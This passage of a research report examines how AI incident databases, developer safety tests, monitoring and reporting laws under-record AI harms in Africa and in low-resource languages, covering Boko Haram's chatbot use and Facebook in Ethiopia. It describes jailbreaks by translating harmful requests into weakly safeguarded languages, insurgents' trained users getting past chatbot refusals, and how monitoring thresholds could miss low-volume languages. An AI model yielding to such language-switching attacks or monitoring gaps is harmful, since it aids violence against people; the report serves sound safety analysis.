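The OECD monitor's 1.3% probably represents more entries than the AI Incident Database's 4.2%. The OECD monitor had about 19,500 entries in late November 2026, so its share is roughly 250. The AI Incident Database has numbered more than 1,700 incidents, so its share is about 70.

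The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026), a typical African entry, describes a fake recording of President Bola Tinubu that a social media commentator circulated. Another OECD entry, *AI-Driven Deepfake and Biometric Fraud Surges Across Africa* (2026), covers account takeovers and thefts in three regions of the continent. The AI Incident Database would normally file such a trend as an "issue" unless the source described identifiable events. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

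Iradukunda suggests that deepfakes and scams dominate because they are easier to discover than harms inside institutions. That is plausible, but their prominence isn't unique to Africa. Richards and colleagues found that deepfake scams are common throughout the AI Incident Database.

Writing on the AI Incident Database's own blog, Iradukunda also argues that the gap is structural and not the databases' fault, because they can record only what becomes public. This is a fair defence of the AI Incident Database, which scans African news sources and fact-checking services, but it is less convincing for the OECD. The 1.3% figure covers 78 months, and for the first 57, before November 2024, the monitor's published method referred only to English articles. The OECD is now relabelling its older entries with the newer models, but this doesn't add events that the original search missed.

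### Why population and AI use are poor yardsticks

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. Its share of records is about a quarter of its population share in the AI Incident Database and a fourteenth in the OECD monitor. A smaller share of people are online in Africa than in the rest of the world, so Africa may have fewer AI incidents per person. Some of the gap could therefore remain even if every incident were recorded. People who never use AI can't receive bad advice from a chatbot, although a deepfake or an automated decision can still harm them.

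Africa's share of the world's AI use would be a better basis for comparison than its share of population, but it is much less certain. Africa's 4.2% of the records would be nearly proportional if Africans accounted for 5% of AI use, but less than half the proportional share if they accounted for 10%.

Even an exact figure for AI use wouldn't show how much harm to expect in Africa, because harm per use can differ between regions. Weaker safeguards in African languages could raise it, but it could also be lower if fewer African hospitals, courts and employers have automated their decisions.

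Africa's share of entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also depends on what the OECD counts elsewhere. In a late-November listing, 12 of the first 20 entries were hazards, in which no harm had yet occurred. They included a bank's forecast of job losses and a researcher's warning about catastrophe, both listed under the United States. Each hazard listed outside Africa lowers Africa's percentage, even if no African harm has gone unrecorded. The only African entry among the 20 was also a hazard, a proposal by Egyptian lawmakers to ban a video game.

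Our World in Data, a statistics website, warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents in regions with less media coverage. Media coverage alone isn't enough to measure the size of the undercount, because that requires knowing how many harms occurred, including those nobody reported.

### Five steps from harm to record

Take the earlier example of a chatbot that gives a mother a dangerous dose in Swahili, but suppose nobody catches the mistake and her child becomes ill. She or a nurse has to notice that the dose caused the illness. Someone has to link the dose to the chatbot. The story then has to become public, in a language that the database scans, and the database has to accept it. The chance that a harm enters the database is the product of five probabilities:

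P(recorded) = P(noticed) × P(linked to AI) × P(made public) × P(in a scanned language) × P(accepted)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the values below are invented. Setting A could be a place with few reporters and little news in the languages that databases scan, and setting B could be a place with more of both.

| Step | Setting A | Setting B | Share recorded in A if only this step matched B |
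|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Linked to AI | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Made public | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4% |
| In a scanned language | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.3% |
| Accepted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| **All five steps** | **1.2%** | **10.6%** | |

Out of 1,000 harms in A, people notice 500 and link 150 of those to AI. Thirty become public, 15 of them in a scanned language, and 12 enter the database. Out of 1,000 harms in B, about 106 do. The rate at each step differs between A and B by at most a factor of two, but together these differences make a harm in B almost nine times as likely to enter the database.

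With these numbers, publicity makes the largest difference, followed closely by language, and it also has the most room for improvement. If the database covered every language perfectly, the share of harms recorded in A would rise from 1.2% to 2.4%. If every harm that people linked to AI became public, the share would rise to 6%. Adding Swahili and Amharic to a news scanner would therefore help, but the scanner would still miss most harms because they would never be publicly linked to AI.

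Language may also be less of a barrier in some countries than in others. Much of the Kenyan and Nigerian press publishes in English, so news of an AI failure in Swahili or Yoruba could still reach an English-only monitor. A story that appears only in an Amharic newspaper or on local radio is probably harder to find.

A Kenyan case shows how hard it can be to link a harm to AI. The AI Incident Database lists an incident under *Government of Kenya* that involves a model used by the country's health authority. A laundry worker in Nairobi was reportedly sent home before surgery and couldn't afford follow-up care. The authority defended the model as equitable. Auditors had to work from a reconstruction of it because nobody had confirmed which version was in use, and few patients could commission such an audit. A deepfake of a president is much easier to identify, since fact-checkers can examine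 the video itself.

Getting a report accepted can be difficult even when the evidence is public. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that when a widely used system fails many people in nearly the same way, it is hard to decide how many incidents to record. A chatbot that repeats one dangerous mistake to thousands of Swahili speakers would raise this problem. The database allows people to report "variants", which involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. Variants don't need outside press coverage, so a second Swahili speaker could report the mistake directly, but the first case would still need a public source.

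The same chain also shows why we can't tell from Africa's share of records how much goes unreported. Africa's 1.3% of OECD entries could correspond to about 10.5% of the world's AI harms if all African harms had A's chance of being recorded and all others had B's, or to only 1.3% if the chances were equal everywhere.

Applying the same ninefold gap to the AI Incident Database would imply that about 28% of all harms occurred in Africa, well above Africa's share of the world's population. The real gap for that database is probably smaller, unless AI harms are unusually common in Africa.

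### An African incident may have nothing to do with an African language

Counting incidents by country doesn't measure failures in African languages. One entry in the AI Incident Database is about a fake video of Kenya's president, William Ruto, speaking French. Another entry, *Kenya's Foreign Affairs Principal Secretary Korir Sing'Oei Reportedly Shared AI-Generated Video*, describes a Kenyan official sharing a fake clip of a CNN journalist praising the country's diplomacy, apparently in English. Both incidents are Kenyan, but neither involves a model that handled Swahili badly.

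Failures in African languages can also happen outside Africa. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Somali to someone in Minneapolis, the incident belongs under the United States, and a researcher who looked only at African entries would miss it. Counting every African entry as a language failure would also be a mistake, because it would include the Ruto video.

Neither database has a standard field for the language in which a person used the AI system. Entries in the OECD monitor include the country, industry, type of harm and affected groups. Incident records in the AI Incident Database cover the date, developer, deployer, people harmed and systems involved. That database also tags the language of each report, but a Kenyan newspaper, for example, may describe a Swahili conversation in English.

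Some incidents in the database also have more detailed labels from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists these labels, which include the city, country and region, and whether the system received text or speech. They don't include the language of that text or speech. An annotator could mention the language in the free-text notes, but nobody can reliably filter or count incidents by language from those notes.

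The remaining option is to search by keyword. Slator's *Machine Translation Mistranslations Database Tracker*, an article from a translation-industry news site, describes searches of the AI Incident Database when it had 1,225 reports. A search for "language" returned 111 results, "translation" returned 42 and "machine translation" returned 21. Some results mentioned the phrase only in passing. A search can also miss a relevant report if the journalist never named the language.

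The best-known result was from 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine-translation error on Facebook. This was a serious language failure with an identifiable victim, but it involved Arabic, which has far more digital text than Swahili or Yoruba.

### Incident 801

The closest match to a low-resource language failure is Incident 801 in the AI Incident Database, *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South*. According to the record, developers of tools that detect AI-generated media prioritised English and Western faces in the training data, so the tools are less accurate on manipulated content from other parts of the world. This makes it harder for journalists and fact-checkers there to expose election fakes. The record lists two developers, True Media and Reality Defender, and its only source is a 2024 *WIRED* article.

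Someone looking for language failures could easily overlook this record. It lists "Non-native English speakers" among the people harmed, a clue to the problem, but doesn't name any of the languages affected. An automated system also classified the incident as intentional misuse by people, under "Malicious Actors & Misuse", so a researcher who filtered for system failures would miss it. That label fits the people who make election fakes, but the record is mainly about detectors that work badly.

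The description doesn't identify a particular election, video or mistaken result either. Under the 2026 guide, an editor might well file the same article as an issue, because the guide normally excludes general patterns without an identifiable event. The record is about detection tools, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot gave someone harmful help in Hausa or Amharic.

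## Failures that became known through interviews, leaked documents and lawsuits

Incident databases depend on someone else making a failure public. In northeast Nigeria, a researcher spent years gaining the trust of former insurgents before they would talk about using chatbots. In Ethiopia, the public learned about Facebook's failures from internal documents leaked by an employee, and later from a lawsuit by the son of a murdered professor. Most people in both places speak low-resource languages, but only in the Ethiopian case is there evidence that language contributed to the failures.

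### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement whose insurgency has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million around Lake Chad, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Most of that happened before chatbots existed. On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study of how the movement's two main factions had used chatbots.

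Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, and most had left by the end of 2024. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

Until then, researchers had mostly relied on what jihadist groups left behind in online forums and Telegram channels, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). These traces can reveal AI-generated propaganda, which the groups want people to see, but not what a commander asked a chatbot in private. Juelich could ask about this only after almost a decade of work on the movement.

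The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said both factions had used chatbots to get help with weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Each faction had specialist units that questioned the chatbots and passed the answers up to commanders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access. The chatbots sometimes refused, but the former members said trained users could get past these refusals.

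The accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and one former member could also describe 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) dates the latest use to mid-2025. Developers have replaced their models several times since then, and the study didn't test whether the same users would get past the newer safeguards.

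Other tests suggest the problem hasn't gone away. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, gave more than two dozen leading models thousands of prompts based on real terrorism cases. According to the New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, the models fully refused only 57% of the prompts, though they refused about 80% of those about explosives. Some of the responses to the other 43% may have been useless to a terrorist. But in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators.

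### What the interviews can establish

The interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram used commercial chatbots in an organised way. Members of two rival factions described training and specialist units, and said the training had come through different contacts, so they are unlikely to have all invented the same story.

The former members' accounts are much weaker evidence that the chatbots made attacks deadlier. They were recalling events from months or years earlier, and some may have been repeating what others told them, since few people could use the tools. People who have left an armed group may also exaggerate what it could do or play down their own role. One said that explosions had become larger after the group consulted AI, but more practice or better materials could have had the same effect. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it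 enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the research and found its chatbot's responses too vague and general to lead to misuse. Souly and colleagues raised the same objection to the 2023 translation attack on GPT-4, but they could send the request again and read the full answers. Nobody outside the companies and Boko Haram can do that with the group's conversations. It is therefore possible that Google is right about the answers it reviewed and the former members are right about answers from other chatbots.

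The other replies were more general. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner for *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that it prohibits terrorist activity, designs its systems to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence, and can disable accounts and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Anthropic pointed to its automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and said that no company could counter these threats alone. In the quoted replies, neither company said whether it had noticed the group's accounts before Juelich's research, which matters more for judging its monitoring than a description of its policies.

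The press accounts of the study don't name the languages the fighters used, so it is unclear whether they got past the safeguards by using Hausa or Kanuri, two of the languages of northeast Nigeria. One former commander told Juelich that users could type or speak their questions, but that doesn't show which language they used. The group also had foreign trainers, who may have worked in English or Arabic.

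Iradukunda discusses the Boko Haram study and low-resource language jailbreaks one after the other, but as separate examples, and they should stay separate. The Boko Haram case shows a gap in monitoring, not a difference in safeguards between languages. If the fighters wrote in English, better safeguards in Hausa would have made no difference.

### Nineteen months from an attack to a record

Incident databases added the case soon after the study was published. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026) is dated 11 July 2026, one day later, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) followed on 6 August. *Incident 1624* covers one episode, in which commanders reportedly consulted a chatbot after a Nigerian army base held off an assault. According to the record, 18 fighters died while training for the next attempt.

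Juelich's study gives no precise date for that attack. The database's editor provisionally dated it to 25 November 2024 by matching it to a newspaper report of an assault on the town of Kukawa. The report, published at the time, didn't mention AI.

Of the five steps from harm to record, noticing the harm was immediate, but linking it to AI took more than 19 months, assuming the date is right. The OECD then took one day to record it and the AI Incident Database took 27, so faster software or a scanner that read Hausa newspapers would have saved less than a month.

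The information that would have revealed the link sooner was scattered. The army could see how the attackers behaved but not what they had asked a chatbot. The companies had access to the conversations, but a question about a vehicle or equipment may look harmless to someone who doesn't know who is asking. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that no one has a secure way to combine what companies, intelligence agencies and researchers know.

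The two records also differ in the strength of their claims. In the OECD entry, a language model wrote that chatbots "directly improved" the group's capabilities and contributed to deaths, which is a stronger claim than the study's own conclusion. The AI Incident Database entry repeatedly uses "reportedly" and includes an explanation of how its editor arrived at the date. Anyone counting confirmed deaths from AI misuse would need to go back to the study, which doesn't give a number.

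### Facebook's safety systems in Ethiopia

The evidence about language is more direct for social media, where companies also use classifiers to find harmful content. HumAngle, a Nigerian news outlet that covers conflict, reports in *AI Cannot Protect What It Does Not Understand* that moderation systems that work well in English often miss incitement in Hausa, Kanuri and Igbo. It bases this on its own reporting and research but gives no error rates. Facebook's record in Ethiopia is better documented, largely because of a leak.

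Facebook's AI recommendation systems choose which posts to show people, and they can spread a post widely because it provokes strong reactions. They can do this in any language because they can learn from clicks and shares. Facebook also uses AI classifiers to find posts that break its rules, so that it can remove them or send them to human moderators. These classifiers have to recognise what a post means, so a threat in a language they don't cover can spread as easily as it would in English but is less likely to be removed.

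In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents. On 5 October she told the US Senate that Ethiopia had six languages and that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of them. Ethiopia has more than 80 languages, so the share supported was even smaller, although a few languages account for most speakers. Later that month CNN reported, based on the documents, that Facebook ranked Ethiopia in its highest tier of countries at risk of conflict, and that employees had repeatedly warned about posts inciting violence in such countries.

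Ethiopia was at war in its northern region of Tigray from November 2020 to November 2022. On 3 November 2021, four weeks after Haugen's testimony, attackers killed Meareg Amare, a university professor, outside his home. In the preceding weeks, Facebook posts had shown his photo, name and address and falsely linked him to a rebel group, according to OkayAfrica's *Can Facebook Be Held Responsible for Violence in Africa?*. The posts stayed online for weeks. His son, Abrham Meareg, said, "I knew it would be a death sentence for my father."

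According to Africanews (2025), a 2022 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the *Observer* found that Facebook was still letting users post content that incited violence, although it knew that such posts were fuelling tensions in Tigray. Facebook's own employees had already described the problem, and the press had published what they wrote.

These sources show that coverage was poor, but not how poor it was in each language, because they give no figures for missed threats or false alarms in Amharic, Oromo or Tigrinya.

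### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. His co-plaintiffs are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group (Fortune, 2022). Tekle had published reports for Amnesty International on violence in the war and received death threats on Facebook. The plaintiffs want Meta to pay about $2.4 billion to victims of hate and violence incited on the platform.

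The plaintiffs mainly allege that Facebook's recommendation systems "prioritized and promoted inciteful, hateful and dangerous content" during the war, in the words of Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024). This goes further than alleging that Facebook failed to remove the posts. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving anything about classifiers in Amharic or Tigrinya, because a company can promote a dangerous post even in a language it moderates well.

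Meta mainly argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case because the company isn't registered in Kenya. But the moderators who handled Ethiopian content had worked there, as Informer East Africa notes. On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's argument and allowed the case to proceed, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether Facebook's systems had contributed to the professor's death.

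When the plaintiffs filed the case, Meta defended its work in Ethiopia outside court. It said that its rules banned hate speech and incitement, that it invested heavily in finding and removing such content, and that it employed people with local knowledge. It also said it was still working to get better at catching harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Those improvements may be real, but Meta gave no error rates that would let an outsider check them, and it said little about how well its systems had worked a year earlier.

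Some of the same questions apply to Swahili, although it has far more digital text than Oromo or Tigrinya. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, published research on how platforms moderate Swahili content, based on a user survey and interviews. It found that Meta applied one global approach, TikTok adapted its approach to different countries, and JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, moderated locally. People speak Swahili differently in Kenya and Tanzania, and a phrase that is a threat in one country may mean little in the other. So a company that reports having Swahili moderators still has to show that those moderators understand the posts they review.

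### How long discovery took, and who paid for it

The two cases took very different amounts of time to become public. In the table, Facebook's problem in Ethiopia begins with the start of the war, although dangerous posts had probably appeared earlier.

| | Boko Haram and chatbots | Facebook in Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Problem began | 2023 | November 2020 |
| Public evidence of the problem | July 2026 | October 2021 |
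| Delay | About 2.5 to 3.5 years | At least 11 months |
| Specific attack or killing | November 2024 (provisional) | November 2021 |
| Public link to an AI system | July 2026 | December 2022 at the latest |
| Delay | About 19 months | At most 13 months |

The Ethiopian case came out sooner partly because the evidence was easier to get. Anyone on Facebook could see the posts, and an employee could copy documents about them. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so the victims of an attack have no way of knowing that such a conversation took place. Harms like these may become harder to detect as people move from public platforms to private chatbots.

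Earlier discovery doesn't always prevent harm, though. The professor's family knew about the danger while he was alive, and Haugen had described the wider problem to the Senate a month before he died. Facebook had enough information to act. In Nigeria, by contrast, the army and the public didn't know that chatbots were involved, and it is unclear how much the companies knew.

In both cases, people who did not run the systems uncovered the failure. Juelich spent years building the relationships that made the interviews possible, and the former fighters took a risk by talking. Haugen gave up a career at Facebook. Abrham Meareg lost his father and then spent more than two years establishing that a court could hear the case. The companies had the conversations, the posts and the records of what their classifiers had flagged, and could have searched them far more easily than an outsider.

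## Which languages AI developers test and what reporting laws require

A developer can only find failures in the languages it tests or monitors. When developers release a major model, they usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on how they tested it and what they found. In some of these reports, the tests of a model's abilities cover far more languages than the tests of its safety.

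### Forty-two languages for ability, seven for safety

The gap is clearest in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Test | Languages | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Global MMLU) | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | 94.0% correct |
| Questions about India (MILU) | English and ten Indian languages | 93.0% correct |
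| Harmful requests | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | 94.67% or 99.53% answered harmlessly |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | The same seven | 0% or 0.34% refused |

In each of the last two rows, the first figure is for the bare model that other companies build on. The second is for Claude's own website, where the model has standing instructions for handling dangerous subjects. A Nigerian start-up that writes no safety instructions of its own gets results closer to the first figure, although classifiers and monitoring, which the tests left out, would stop some of the harmful answers.

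Arabic, English and French are widely spoken in Africa, but none of the seven languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa. Each result in the table is a single average over all the languages tested. Anthropic has since released a successor, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on harmful requests and jailbreaks by type of harm, but not by language. The main test uses conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, so some may well be in languages other than English, but readers can't tell which. OpenAI built the test around cases where earlier models had responded badly. This is a sensible way to find hard prompts, but a bad answer in a language such as Yoruba can be included only if someone has noticed it.

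OpenAI has published results by language before. In 2024, it worked with outside researchers to test GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The tests measured reasoning, reading comprehension and truthfulness, but not refusals.

The multilingual evaluation in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* tests how well two safety classifiers answer exam questions in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI warns that the test doesn't directly assess how well the models classify content. This limitation matters because the larger model did far worse on UbuntuGuard in African languages than in English.

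Google publishes a card for each model. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, it reported "multilingual safety" as one number, the change since the previous model, and did not name the languages. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists a card from October 2026, a year later, for its newer flagship, Gemini 4 Argon.

Two older papers went further. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 charted unsafe answers and needless refusals separately for English and seven other languages, none of them African. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested safety in 50 languages for its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model and checked for scores below 60 out of 100. R1 had none, but 60 is a lenient threshold. Both companies have newer models, but the papers show that a large developer can practically test safety language by language.

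### What an average can hide

GPT-4o's card also gave scores for older models. These are OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo on school science questions.

| English | Swahili | Yoruba | Northern Sotho | Hausa | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.3% | 62.1% | 27.3% | 26.9% | 26.1% | 6.1% |

The average across the six languages is 38%, but the model didn't score close to that in any of them. Most of the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored much lower than that in Amharic, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

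With six languages, a score of 6% at least pulls the average down noticeably. With 42 it nearly disappears. Suppose a model scores 94% in 41 languages and 6.1% in Amharic:

average = (41 × 94 + 6.1) ÷ 42 = 91.9%

The near-total failure in Amharic lowers the model's average by about two points. The model would still score higher than Claude Sonnet 5, which averaged 89.0% on Global MMLU. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%. It almost certainly has no gap that large, but a model that scored zero in one language and 96.3% in the rest would have the same average.

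A low average failure rate limits how high the rate can be in any one language. On Claude's website, 0.47% of harmful requests across the seven languages got a harmful answer. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate in the worst one was at most 3.3% (0.47 × 7), which would mean the other six had no failures. The overall rate for the bare model was 5.33%, so by the same calculation one language could have had a failure rate as high as 37%.

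These limits apply only to the languages tested, so the 0.47% figure gives some assurance about Hindi but none about Hausa. Claude Haiku 4.5's results in Yoruba showed that readers can't safely extrapolate from other languages.

### What companies disclose about monitoring

After releasing a model, developers disclose what they find mainly through threat reports, which describe groups that misused the model and how the company stopped them. OpenAI's reports have included influence campaigns around elections in Rwanda and Ghana. These reports cover only cases the company caught, so readers can't tell how many it missed or whether it missed more in Hausa than in English.

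Tools that summarise conversations could give a wider view. Anthropic described one, Clio, in 2024. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, the tool groups similar summaries, and another model labels the groups. Staff can then look for worrying patterns without reading people's chats. Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations in several languages and found that it recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy, which is again an average over languages.

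Anthropic's ordinary classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked Claude to translate it, but Clio picked up those conversations.

Clio's privacy protection may hide problems in languages with few users, though, because it discards groups with too few users to avoid exposing individuals. Suppose a sample of a million conversations includes 500 in Hausa, spread evenly over 50 topics, and the tool discards any group with fewer than 20 users. Each Hausa topic has at most ten users, so the tool would discard all 50. If the tool groups conversations by subject regardless of language, the Hausa conversations would remain in larger groups, but staff might not see that a problem was concentrated in Hausa.

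When outside customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses a monitor to check all of the model's tool use for signs that it is acting against its instructions. Even with this coverage, people outside the company would need the monitor's error rates by language to know how much it catches in Hausa.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

Companies choose what to include in their threat reports, but since 2025 some have also had legal duties to report incidents. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

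SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

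A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

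SB 53 also requires developers to publish a list of the languages each new model supports. For this list, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card links to a help article about changing ChatGPT's language setting. Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual and adds that "output quality varies by language". Listing a language doesn't commit a developer to testing safety in it.

The EU's threshold is much lower. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents. These include a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds deadlines and lists what a report should contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but Article 55 still applies to it.

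| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom, and by when | Language or place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Neither required |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office, within 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | Neither on the code's list |
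| Kenya's Data Protection Act | Organisations that control personal data | Unauthorised access to personal data with a real risk of harm | The Data Commissioner, within 72 hours | Language not required |
| Nigeria's Data Protection Act | Organisations that control personal data | A data breach likely to put people's rights at risk | The Data Protection Commission, within 72 hours | Language not required |

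Under SB 53, the developer also has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. Reports under the EU code should include the "victim or affected group" and the inputs that led to the harmful output. The AI Office could therefore probably tell from a careful report that a conversation was in Swahili, but it couldn't count such cases unless it recorded the language separately.

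### Kenya, Nigeria and the African Union

The Kenyan and Nigerian laws in the table are general data-protection laws. They would cover an AI agent that sent patient records to a stranger, as one did in the safety institutes' test, but not a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. Kenya adopted a national AI strategy in 2025, and by early 2026 lawmakers in both countries were considering AI bills. The Nigerian bill would require operators of high-risk systems to file yearly impact assessments. These could reveal general weaknesses, but the assessment requirement would not make operators report a particular death within days.

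The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy encourages member states to make rules for AI. It is not binding and does not require companies to report anything.

### Would harm to a Swahili speaker reach a regulator?

If the mother who follows a chatbot's advice in Swahili gives her child a dangerous dose and the child dies, SB 53 wouldn't require a report, because the death doesn't fall into any of the four categories. That would still be true if the same mistake killed a hundred children in separate households. Kenya's data-protection law wouldn't apply either, since nobody gained access to personal data.

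The EU rule might apply to a death in Kenya, because a death is a serious incident and the definition doesn't limit where it happens. But the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so a company's lawyers could argue that such a death isn't covered. The Act's separate rule for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, is clearer but less helpful here, because it requires companies to report to the EU country where the incident occurred.

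| Harm in Kenya | California | EU | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child dies after wrong advice on a dose | No | Arguable | No |
| Insurgents use a chatbot's advice on ordinary explosives and kill 60 people | No | Arguable | No |
| An agent leaks patient records | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| A chatbot gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Yes | Arguable | No |

The second row is close to what former Boko Haram members described. The number of deaths does not affect whether that attack is reportable under SB 53, because ordinary explosives are not on the law's list of weapons and people carried out the attack. In the last row, the developer would have to report to an emergency office in Sacramento, which has no duty under SB 53 to tell Kenya. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to that office, but the same definition applies.

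Even a clear duty to report an incident starts only once the company knows about it. Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days from the day it discovers the incident. The EU code also asks companies to look for incidents, and suggests searching police and media reports, social media and incident databases. A harm that happened in Swahili or Amharic is least likely to appear in those sources. For the child who died, the most useful evidence is the conversation itself, and whether the company finds it depends on how well its monitoring works in Swahili.

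### Should developers put the most-used languages first?

A developer could argue that testing only a few languages makes the best use of a limited number of reviewers. Most conversations take place in a few languages, and the worst harms, such as help with biological weapons, deserve the most attention in each of those languages. Africans also use some of these products relatively little. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Nigerians used Claude about a fifth as much as their working-age population would predict.

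Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests in English for every five in Yoruba, and fails at the rates TukaBench found for Claude Haiku 4.5 on translated prompts, which were 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba. It would give about 20 harmful answers in English and three in Yoruba. A developer who wanted the fewest harmful answers overall would start with English, even though a harmful request in Yoruba is 29 times as likely to succeed.

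But the calculation requires the 58% figure, which a developer has only after testing in Yoruba. Without testing a language, a developer has no evidence that it is a low priority. Traffic figures can also mislead, since people who get poor answers in Yoruba may switch to English or give up, which makes demand for Yoruba look smaller than it is.

For the most dangerous subjects, how much a weakness in Zulu matters depends little on how many of a company's customers speak Zulu. Someone who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards, as researchers did with GPT-4 in 2023.

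Usage also doesn't fully explain which languages companies choose. Anthropic's seven languages leave out Spanish, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but include Mandarin and Russian, although the company doesn't offer Claude in mainland China or Russia. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as covering several scripts or the languages of hostile governments.

Ranking languages by use and severity is a fair way to decide how thoroughly to test each one, but a much weaker reason to skip safety testing entirely in a language like Yoruba, in which Anthropic already tests how well its models answer exam questions. A safety test costs more because a Yoruba reader has to check the answers, but a few hundred prompts would have been enough to detect a failure rate near 58%.

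## Which investments in testing and monitoring would close the gaps

A few dozen prompts are enough to reveal a failure rate near 58%, but most gaps between English and another language are smaller. Finding these smaller gaps takes more prompts, people who can read the answers, and monitoring that covers enough conversations in the language.

### How many prompts a language needs

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English, and a tester wants to know whether it refuses fewer in Hausa. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there (5% significance) and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that is (80% power). The number of prompts needed in each language is then about

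n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 83%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1411) ÷ 0.0049, or about 370 prompts.

| Refusal rate in English | Refusal rate in Hausa | Prompts needed in each language |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 80% | 196 |
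| 90% | 83% | 370 |
| 90% | 87% | 1,770 |

A tester using 100 prompts, the size of TukaBench's translated set, would detect the fall to 83% only about three times in ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for comparing two models, and its worked example is for detecting a difference of just 3 percentage points.

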